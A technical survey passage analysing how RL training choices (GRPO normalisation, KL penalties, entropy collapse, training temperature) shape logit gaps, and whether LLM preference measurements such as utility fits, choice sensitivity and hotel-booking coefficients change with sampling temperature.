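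| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answers 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Close to filtered | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Concentrated | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The concentrated policy is very different from the filtered model, but it is right 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the filtered model. Once β falls below about 0.064, the extra accuracy outweighs the larger KL penalty, and the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective. If training ended there, an observer who subtracted the reference model's log odds would find that training had raised the log odds of answer 3 over answer 1 by 2.28, and would infer a reward-to-noise ratio slightly larger than the one in the worked case. The true ratio is zero, because the two answers earned the same reward.

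### Reward normalisation in GRPO

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This advantage, rather than the raw reward, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

| Reward if wrong | Reward if right | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage, right answer | Advantage, wrong answer |
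|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 4.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The division removes the scale of the reward almost entirely. The version in *fg-expo* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so extremely small rewards would still give smaller advantages. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, it enters the objective separately, after the division, so β is weighed against 1.73 and −0.58 whatever rewards the developer chose. In the theory, multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the ratio by ten, but here it has no effect.

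We can calculate what β is weighed against on average. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the training update equals the group's standard deviation. Averaged over all possible groups of four answers, with one update per group, GRPO behaves as though the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer were between 1.62 and 1.73, depending on how often the model succeeds. With a one-token answer and β = 0.5, the shift in log odds settles at about 3.4 whether the rewards were 0 and 1 or 0 and 10. In groups of sixteen, the effective gap ranges from 1.93, when the model is right half the time, to nearly 3.87, when it is almost always right or almost always wrong. So the ratio depends partly on the number of answers per group, which a developer is likely to choose for cost and stability, and not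 on the size of the reward.

The division also removes differences in reward scale between prompts. Suppose a developer gives 10 points for not deleting a user's files and 1 point for correct punctuation. If the model succeeds equally often at both, the two tasks produce identical advantages. Changing the temperature of a finished model preserves the relative strength of its preferences, but GRPO can remove that information before it reaches the weights.

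The prompt's difficulty takes its place. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that prompts the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, get extra weight because their rewards have a small standard deviation. A right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by 4.13 when one answer in sixteen is right, but by only 2 when eight are.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and keeps the subtraction. *Aryabhata 2* and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* also leave out the division, while DAPO keeps it. The experimental results are mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 97.2%, 87.1% and 58.3% on three sets of maths problems, against 95.1%, 84.2% and 54.1% without it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt the final results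 on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Both papers compare accuracy, which developers naturally care about, and nobody in this debate is trying to preserve the magnitude of the reward for its own sake.

If β is zero, dropping the division doesn't restore a definite ratio. Multiplying every reward by ten then makes every gradient ten times as large, which is like taking bigger steps. AdamW, the optimiser used in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, mostly removes this effect because it divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size. AdamW preserves the differences between prompts. If there is a KL penalty, it also preserves the ratio of reward to penalty, because it rescales both together.

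Some methods never use reward magnitudes at all. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling from the reference model. Only the order of the scores matters, so any rescaling or stretching that preserves the order gives the same target. They prove that in the target policy, the average shift in log odds between the best and the worst of n answers is

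(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

That is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. The shift comes entirely from the number of answers the developer decided to draw, although it looks like a reward-to-noise ratio.

### Entropy collapse

Without a penalty to limit them, a model's log odds should keep growing as long as training continues, and its choices should become less and less random. Researchers often observe this loss of randomness and call it entropy collapse.

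Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a sharp early drop in entropy across a large number of runs. According to a summary on Leon Ericsson's blog, they trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and a KL coefficient of zero. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted test performance R to entropy H with the curve

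R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and data set. On this account the model buys its performance with entropy, and the ceiling is b − a, when the entropy runs out.

They attribute the drop in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours tend to have higher advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do. The covariance was mostly positive in their runs, because a model that is good at a task mostly succeeds with tokens it already favours. A wide logit gap after such training may therefore reflect an initial tendency that the reward happened to confirm repeatedly.

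Later results complicate the idea of a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on the AIME kept rising while entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. So a more random model can be about as capable as a less random one, or more capable, and the size of a model's logit gaps isn't a measure of how well it learned what the reward favoured.

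Jin and colleagues also show that entropy depends heavily on a setting that the theory does not include. GRPO limits how far a single round of updates can change a token's probability, by default to 20% in either direction. *DAPO* points out that this limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is higher than any probability can go. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 28%. When Jin and colleagues made only that change, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. When they instead let probabilities fall by up to 28%, entropy collapsed more severely than under any other setting they compared. Making more updates on each batch of answers sped up the change in entropy, whether it was rising or falling, and less varied training data generally led to lower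 entropy.

The reward function was the same in the runs with different limits. If the randomness left in the model measured how much it cared about correct answers, raising a limit from 20% to 28% would have made it care much less.

Jin and colleagues found that training on maths also lowered the model's entropy on prompts from other domains, although by less. Maths training may therefore have widened some of the logit gaps in a model's answers about, say, holiday destinations, even though it never rewarded choosing one destination over another.

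A KL penalty helps, but not reliably. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO with a coefficient of 0.04 collapsed later but ended up considerably less accurate than the paper's own method. *ARMOR* (2026) describes how a model can collapse despite an ordinary penalty, because the penalty is large for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference model but small for abandoning all but a few of the likely ones. A model that has dropped most of its correct answers this way has not reached the optimum, even though the developer set a β and could write down a ratio. Cui and colleagues instead penalise only the tokens with the highest covariance. The same group's *Recipe* (2025), a page for users of the verl training software, reports over ten times the entropy of the ordinary run at that run's plateau, and an average score of 52.2 instead of 45.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Because this penalty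 applies only to some tokens, its strength isn't the β in the formula.

### Training temperature and moving references

Another way to keep training random is to sample the training answers at a temperature above 1. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared several temperatures while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a top-p filter at 0.95.

| Training temperature | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | Omni-MATH-500 (%) |
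|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |

They report that runs at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps. They suggest this happens because a model that has started to repeat itself or write nonsense rarely samples a coherent answer at a low temperature, so it has nothing better to learn from. Adding a min-p filter at a temperature of 1.2 cut the AIME score to 11.5%, although one might expect the filter to make the high temperature safer.

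This undermines the assumption that the training temperature is always 1. If everything else followed the theory, training at 1.2 with a reward-to-noise ratio of 2 would leave a logit gap of 2.4. Sampling the finished model at 1 would then produce the better option 92% of the time instead of 88%. This correction assumes that the training software also computed its probabilities and its KL penalty at 1.2, and that the filter made no difference.

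T1 also departs from the theory in its reference model. Hou and colleagues worried that a fixed reference would hold training back, so they continually update it towards the model being trained. For a simpler case, suppose a developer finishes a run with a ratio of 2, makes the result the new reference, and repeats the same training. Each round adds 2 to the log odds, so three rounds shift them by 6, although the reward gap and β stay the same. Updating the reference continuously has the same effect, so the log odds have no final value to settle at.

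*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and, in experiments that start from untrained networks, measures the KL penalty from the version of the model that wrote the current batch of answers. The penalty's coefficient is 0.04, and without it GRPO got worse as training went on when rewards were sparse. But this penalty only slows the model's movement and doesn't limit how far it can eventually go from its starting point. Someone who found "β = 0.04" in a list of training settings would need to know what the penalty was measured from before putting the number into the formula.

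### Calibration after training

A model is calibrated if about 88% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 88% are right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a single change of temperature largely corrected its calibration.

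If a single temperature restores calibration, training must have multiplied most of the log odds by roughly the same number. The KL-regularised formula instead adds a reward term to the reference log odds, which has the same effect only if the reward terms are proportional to those log odds. For example, if the reference model had log odds of 1 and 2 on two questions and the reward terms were 0.5 and 1, the trained log odds would be 1.5 and 3, and sampling at T = 1.5 would restore the originals. So either the reward terms were roughly proportional to the reference log odds, or training scaled up the log odds regardless of the reward. Restoring calibration with one temperature doesn't show which happened. In either case, on factual questions, a log-odds gap that one temperature can calibrate is more naturally a measure of confidence than of strength of preference.

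Jin and colleagues provide a newer, looser test, which requires only that correct answers get higher probabilities than incorrect ones. The Qwen model generally passed before training. After GRPO, the average log-probability per token had risen for both kinds of answer, and the gap between them had narrowed. An entropy penalty, which encourages collapse, made the separation worse, and an entropy bonus improved it.

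They conclude that the model became overconfident and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The overconfidence is clear, but the second conclusion doesn't follow from the narrowing alone. For example, a model might give each token of its correct answers a probability of 0.9 and each token of its incorrect answers 0.8, with one alternative token each time. The log-probabilities are −0.11 and −0.22. Doubling the logit gaps raises the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.94 and the log-probabilities to −0.01 and −0.06. The distance between the log-probabilities has more than halved, but halving the logit gaps would restore the original model exactly. The results are therefore compatible with the kind of uniform sharpening that Kadavath and colleagues could mostly repair, and also with a real loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

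### Working backwards from a logit gap

Suppose a researcher finds a logit gap of 2 between two single-token options and knows that the reference model gave both equal probability. Any of the following training runs could have produced that gap. The runs without a penalty follow the idealised process from the start of this section.

| Training | Reward gap | β | Reward gap divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
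| KL penalty, run to the optimum | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The same, at a training temperature of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No penalty, stopped at t = 2 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| No penalty, stopped at t = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | undefined |
| GRPO with a penalty and groups of four | any | 0.84 | any |

The gap doesn't identify the reward or β, and for the last three runs no fact about the ratio of the two would explain it. Even the gap's sign is only moderately good evidence about which option earned more, because collapse can create a gap between options with equal rewards.

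Knowing the training settings helps, but they don't determine the reward for each step when an answer has several tokens. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove this for KL-regularised training, where the potential shaping described earlier again leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

A developer with the reward function, the reference model and the trained model could check whether the theory holds for a particular run. For many one-token choices, they would plot the shift in log odds from the reference model to the trained model against the reward gap. If the points fall on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1/β, the model has a reward-to-noise ratio in the intended sense. If they scatter or follow a line with a different slope, β doesn't describe what training did.

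A model trained by RLHF with a fixed reference model and a substantial penalty has a reasonable chance of passing this test. A reasoning model trained with DAPO can't pass, because its training has no β to compare the slope with. For such a model, the view that preference strength is in the weights would have to rely on the logit gap alone, since training can't supply the unit it was supposed to. This is less of a problem for the deployed-system view, because a product chooses at definite odds however its weights were produced.

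## Whether measured preferences change with temperature

Researchers usually infer a model's preferences from its choices. For a single prompt with a one-token answer, the effect of temperature on the odds can be calculated in advance. But preference studies pool hundreds or thousands of choices across different questions and orderings and fit a utility to each option. Whether these utilities also scale with temperature depends on what else varies among the pooled choices.

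### Utilities that correlate across temperatures

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by replying "A" or "B". They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled ten answers at T = 1.0, and turned the counts into choice probabilities.

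They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a random utility model like the one that describes softmax sampling, except that the noise is normal instead of Gumbel and each outcome has its own amount of it.

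The means fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that the order of the outcomes stays the same when the temperature changes, but no evidence that the strength of the preferences does, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three outcomes have means of 0, 1 and 3 at T = 1, and halving T changes them to 0, 2 and 6, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every gap has doubled. The Thurstonian formula also has a free scale, because multiplying every μ and σ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. The fit therefore needs a convention to fix the units, and a change of temperature can then show up in the σs, which a correlation between means doesn't measure.

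The result also supports stable spacing, though less firmly than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. If the 500 utilities follow a bell curve, replacing each with its rank discards all the spacing, yet the ranks still correlate with the original utilities at about 0.977. A correlation above 0.99 therefore rules out a distortion that large, but not one somewhat smaller. At exactly 0.99, the errors in predicting one set of utilities from the other have a standard deviation 14% as large as that of the utilities themselves. Neighbours in a list of 500 are much closer together than that, so many could swap places.

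Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models choose more decisively and that preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fall below 1% for the largest. They take both trends as signs that preferences become more coherent with scale. Temperature affects both measures. If a model's logits favour x over y by 0.5 and y over z by 0.5, and it samples one answer for each of the three pairs, the answers form a cycle 21% of the time at T = 1 and 3% of the time at T = 0.25. Larger models may well have more coherent preferences, but wider logit gaps alone would produce some of this trend.

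### Choice sensitivity at five temperatures

Jeff Helzner estimated strength itself at several temperatures. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, starts from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, on which an agent assigns probabilities to what might happen and utilities to the results, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Real agents only approximate this, so the statistical model gives each option a probability proportional to

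exp(sensitivity × expected utility)

Utilities run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. An agent with a sensitivity of zero chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite sensitivity it always picks the best option. At a sensitivity of 100, an advantage of 0.02 in expected utility gives log odds of 2, the same as the reward-to-noise ratio in the worked case. Sensitivity corresponds to κ/T in Buchanan and Foster's notation, where κ is their scale constant and T is temperature.

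The experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the model chose which insurance claim to send for investigation, and the result was how many of two investigators agreed that the claim deserved it. In the other, it chose between gambles on urns that paid from $0 to $3, some with partly unknown contents. Each task had a pool of 30 options, and each problem offered two to four of them. About 100 problems in three orders each gave 300 choices at every temperature.

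The model first wrote a short assessment of every claim or gamble, then, in a separate call, chose among these assessments rather than the raw descriptions. Helzner converted the assessments into lists of numbers and estimated the model's beliefs, utilities and sensitivity together. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were very imprecise, but the estimate of sensitivity was much more precise.

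The table gives the average change in sensitivity for an increase of 1 in temperature.

| Model and task | Temperatures | Slope | 90% interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
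| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity almost certainly fell as the temperature rose, but the probability that it fell at every step is only about 0.1 on each task.

The data are too uncertain to rule out an effect of temperature on Claude. On the insurance task, Claude's median sensitivity went from 71 to 53, 73, 71 and 55 as the temperature rose, which looks like noise around a flat line. But the slope's standard deviation is about 22, so the slope would have to be about −36 for the data to show a decline with 95% probability. A slope that steep would take sensitivity from about 86 at T = 0 to about 50 at T = 1. GPT-4o's slope on the same task was less steep than that, so the experiment would probably have missed an equal effect in Claude.

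Anthropic's service doesn't accept temperatures above 1, which is part of the problem. The narrower range makes the error in the slope about 40% larger, assuming equally precise estimates at each temperature. Helzner puts the probability that GPT-4o's slope on the insurance task is steeper than Claude's at 0.82, and dropping GPT-4o's results at T = 1.5 barely changes that probability. This suggests that the two models respond to temperature differently, but is far from showing it.

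### A fivefold test

A negative slope shows only that sensitivity falls as temperature rises. If temperature were the only source of noise, sensitivity would be inversely proportional to T, so a fivefold rise in temperature would cut it to a fifth. Helzner doesn't test for this proportionality, but the published medians make it possible to do so. The table gives GPT-4o's results on the urns beside two predictions. One assumes that temperature is the only source of noise and matches the median at T = 1.5. The other adds the same amount of noise at every temperature and matches the medians at both ends of the temperature range.

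| T | Median sensitivity | 90% interval | Predicted, temperature the only noise | Predicted, with fixed noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 74 to 167 | infinite | 110 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 73 to 164 | 261 | 103 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 to 155 | 112 | 83 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 57 to 126 | 78 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 36 to 80 | 52 | 52 |

The median falls by a factor of 2 between T = 0.3 and T = 1.5, rather than 5. If the two estimates are independent, a rough 90% interval for the factor is 1.2 to 3.6, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

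The same test rules out a fivefold fall in Claude's sensitivity, although the slopes were inconclusive. Claude's temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 also differ by a factor of five, and its median sensitivity on the urns rose from 56 at 0.2 to 66 at 1.0. The ratio of sensitivity at 0.2 to sensitivity at 1.0 has a rough interval of 0.5 to 1.5, so these results can't settle whether Claude's sensitivity falls at all.

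GPT-4o's medians from T = 0.7 upwards are close to what we would expect if temperature were the only source of noise. The large discrepancies are at T = 0 and 0.3, which suggests a second, fixed source that matters most when sampling adds little noise. If the variances of the two sources add, sensitivity is proportional to 1/√(s² + T²), where s is the temperature that would produce as much noise as the fixed source. Matching this formula to the medians at the lowest and highest temperatures gives an s of about 0.8. All five medians are compatible with the formula, but their intervals are wide, and the formula is only approximate because the fixed noise may not have a Gumbel distribution.

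A finite estimate at T = 0 should be read with care because the statistical method can't return an infinite one. It combines the data with a prior distribution that makes extremely high sensitivities unlikely. The prior doesn't seem to be the main determinant of the estimates, though. The data narrowed the uncertainty in the logarithm of sensitivity to roughly a third of what it was under the prior, and GPT-4o's slope on the urns stayed between −36.8 and −44.8 under three other priors.

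The software divides the logits by T for every token it samples, and these results are consistent with that. But they show that multiplying by T doesn't always recover a trained gap. On the urns, that calculation gives 32 at T = 0.3 and 84 at T = 1.0, when it should give the same number at both.

### Noise that remains at temperature zero

The order of the options is a likely source of the extra noise. Helzner found a position bias in preliminary runs and so presented each problem in three orders. But the statistical model has no term for position. If GPT-4o picks one urn when it comes first and another when it comes last, the fit treats the disagreement as randomness, even if each answer was predictable.

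Suppose a model's logits favour A over B by 1 because of the options' content, and favour whichever option comes first by 2. A then leads by 3 when it comes first, and B leads by 1 when it comes first. A researcher asks the question equally often in both orders and pools the answers.

| T | Share of A, A listed first | Share of A, B listed first | Pooled share of A | Pooled log odds | Pooled log odds × T |
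|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

When an option's position influences the model's choice more than its content does, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 weakens the preference pooled over both orders, and at 0 the model looks indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues pool their counts this way, so the effect could change their utilities in such cases.

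Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by averaging log odds instead of choices. The log odds at T = 1 are 3 with A first and −1 with B first, and their average, 1, is the part that comes from content. At any other temperature above zero, multiplying the average by T gives 1 again. The researcher needs either the logits or enough samples to estimate each order's odds, and collecting enough samples becomes impractical at low temperatures.

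Temperature also affects more than one stage of the pipeline in Helzner's experiment. The model wrote new assessments at every temperature, so the texts it chose between at T = 1.5 differed from those at T = 0. An odd assessment could make a good gamble look bad, and in the second call the model could then choose sensibly between misleading descriptions. Helzner stresses that the estimates describe the whole pipeline and that the experiment can't show whether temperature acted on the assessments, the choices or both.

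A poor fit can also look like noise. Someone who chose urns by a consistent rule unrelated to expected utility would get a low sensitivity. An agent that dislikes unknown odds might also get a lower sensitivity, or the fit might account for the dislike by assigning it pessimistic beliefs. Rounding on busy servers, described earlier, adds some real variation at T = 0, but it affects only near-ties at a given token and probably explains little of the gap between 107 and 261.

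### Order and intensity at a single temperature

Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1 in all their experiments, so they didn't test the effect of changing it. They did test whether strength is stable when something else that should be irrelevant changes. If strength isn't stable, a single number for it would be hard to defend even at a fixed temperature.

They built 170 portfolios by combining 17 expected returns, from 2% to 18%, with ten levels of risk, and tested twelve models, seven of them with downloadable weights. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model assigned it a higher probability. Every model also passed the continuity test, in which one portfolio changed gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and the model's preference crossed from the reference to the changing portfolio at some point.

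The table gives the results of three other tests, each scored from 0 to 1. The transitivity score is the share of triples in which the model's three pairwise preferences are consistent with a single ranking. The score for identical portfolios is 1 if the model is equally likely to choose either label when both describe the same portfolio. The last score is 1 if adding a clearly inferior third portfolio leaves the odds between the original two unchanged.

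| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Inferior third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
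| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of measured preferences is much more robust than their intensity. In a single comparison between two identical portfolios, a score of 0.001 means log odds of about 7.6. Anyone who saw one logit gap of that size and didn't swap the labels would mistake it for a very strong preference.

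But temperature complicates the comparison between order and intensity. The transitivity test uses only the direction of each gap, so for a model whose logits are known the score is the same at any T above zero. The score for the third portfolio is

2 / (1 + exp(|change in log odds|))

and halving T doubles the change in log odds. A comparison that scores 0.12 at T = 1 would score less than 0.01 at T = 0.5 and about 0.41 at T = 2, with the same weights.

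A low score can therefore mean that the model's preferences are unstable or that all its logit gaps are large. Gemma 4 has the lowest score, 0.122, and the largest κ, 1.48 logits per unit of utility, where a unit is one percentage point of expected return. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score, 0.920, and the smallest κ, 0.039. If we take the average scores at face value, the third portfolio shifted Gemma's log odds by 2.7 and Llama's by 0.16. Dividing by κ gives shifts of about 1.8 units of utility for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. Llama's preferences may therefore be less stable than Gemma's when measured in utility, even though its score is higher.

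Scale is only part of the explanation. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, the scores for the third portfolio were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, which correspond to shifts of about 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11. The shift grew elevenfold while κ grew fourfold, so the more sharply trained models were also less stable relative to their own scale.

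They suggest repeating the estimates at other fixed temperatures as a check. The estimated attitude to risk should stay the same, while the slope of the sampled choices should change in inverse proportion to T. This would be a cleaner version of the fivefold test, because their method removes position bias and the model writes nothing before its answer.

### Hotel bookings under greedy decoding

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured the preferences of 28 models, all at T = 0, without random sampling. It gave the models 3,600 choices between hotels, based on 179 real properties in New York, and used a logit model to estimate how strongly price, review scores and other features affected each model's bookings.

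The estimated effects vary widely between models. The coefficient on the logarithm of price was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. According to these figures, making a room 10% more expensive than an otherwise equal one reduces the odds of booking it by nearly half for GPT-5.4 and by about 4% for the Qwen model. Kireyev interprets the overall size of a model's coefficients as decisiveness, and finds that more capable models tend to be more decisive.

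Decisiveness in this sense can't be the size of the logit gaps, because greedy choices don't depend on it. At T = 0, the coefficients measure how closely the bookings follow the fitted formula. A model gets small coefficients if it uses features that the formula omits, combines features differently, or often chooses by position. These are all legitimate things to measure, but none is a reward-to-noise ratio.

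Dividing one coefficient by another removes their overall size, as in the trade-off measurements described earlier. Kireyev uses the ratio of the review and price coefficients to calculate how much each model would pay for one more point in a hotel's review score at a nightly rate of $250. The amounts range from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, and they are almost unrelated to decisiveness. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, its Mini version $222 and its Nano version $500. Decoding noise can't explain the differences among these three, because none of them was sampled at a positive temperature to get these amounts.

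Kireyev repeated the test with sampling on some of the models and reports that the results for price and quality persisted. The dollar amounts changed with the format of the question, though the models stayed in the same order. These results fit the idea that trade-offs survive a change of temperature. They are weak evidence about the strength of preferences because, as with the correlations in *Utility Engineering*, a finding can keep its direction and proportions while its overall size changes.

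Five of the models were "position-locked", meaning that they nearly always booked whichever hotel came first. Llama 3.1 8B did so 88% of the time. In the portfolio experiment at T = 1, the same model treated identical options most equally of the twelve models, with an average split of about 58 to 42. The tasks are different, so the comparison proves nothing by itself, but greedy decoding could produce this contrast. Under greedy decoding, a slight lean towards the first option decides every choice in which the features have a smaller effect than the lean, and Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest κ in the portfolio experiment. Kireyev found that sampling from the locked models either left the lock in place or turned the bookings into noise that had little to do with the hotels, so it didn't uncover a usable preference in either case.

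### Preferences that a model states in numbers

All of these studies infer the strength of a preference from how often a model chooses something. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to write down the probability of each choice. In a typical prompt, they described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 American airports, and asked how likely the traveller was to choose each as a destination. They tested nine Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and also asked about restaurants and consumer products.

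The researchers normally used a temperature of 0.2 and repeated each question up to twenty times. The most likely destinations stabilized quickly, while the unlikely ones kept changing. For Indianapolis, the 70-billion-parameter Llama produced 19 destinations in one answer and 32 across twenty, while the 8-billion-parameter version produced 29 and 100. The researchers also tried ten temperatures and repeated the experiments with greedy decoding, and report that the main patterns held.

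Greedy decoding has a different effect here because the magnitudes are part of the text. If a model at T = 0 outputs 0.30 for Atlanta and 0.10 for Orlando, an observer can read off a stated ratio of 3 to 1. If the same model had to name one destination at T = 0, it might output Atlanta every time, and the ratio would be lost. Setting T to zero therefore removes information about preference strength only when that information is in the frequency of the answers.

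A stated number is not obviously a better guide to what the model prefers. The prompts asked about an imagined traveller, so the answers are closer to predictions than to the model's own preferences. A model that writes 3 to 1 also need not choose at those odds. Huang and colleagues chose their method to study whether the distributions are reproducible. They found much larger differences between models than between prompts. Llama models of different sizes had the same five leading destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, so stability across temperatures doesn't mean that different models state similar preferences.

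The form of the answer can also change the apparent strength of a preference. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a list of twelve, which included writing a short poem, designing a deep-sea creature and planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. In one version they answered in free text, and in the other a structured format forced them to select an option. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into ratings, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but the sizes often differed substantially, and for some tasks by more than sampling error would explain.

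Free text let the models reason before choosing and also let them refuse both options, which they often did when both tasks were harmful. Those refusals left fewer choices for estimating the lowest ratings. Operators pick the answer format, just as they pick the temperature, and might switch to structured output only because another program has to read the result. Here too, the direction of a preference changed less than its size.

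### Models not covered

The estimates at several temperatures come mainly from models released in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues report their temperature check for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The portfolio experiment includes Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, but only at T = 1 and without reasoning. The hotel benchmark includes GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, but its main results are all from T = 0. None of these studies covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the summer and autumn of 2026.
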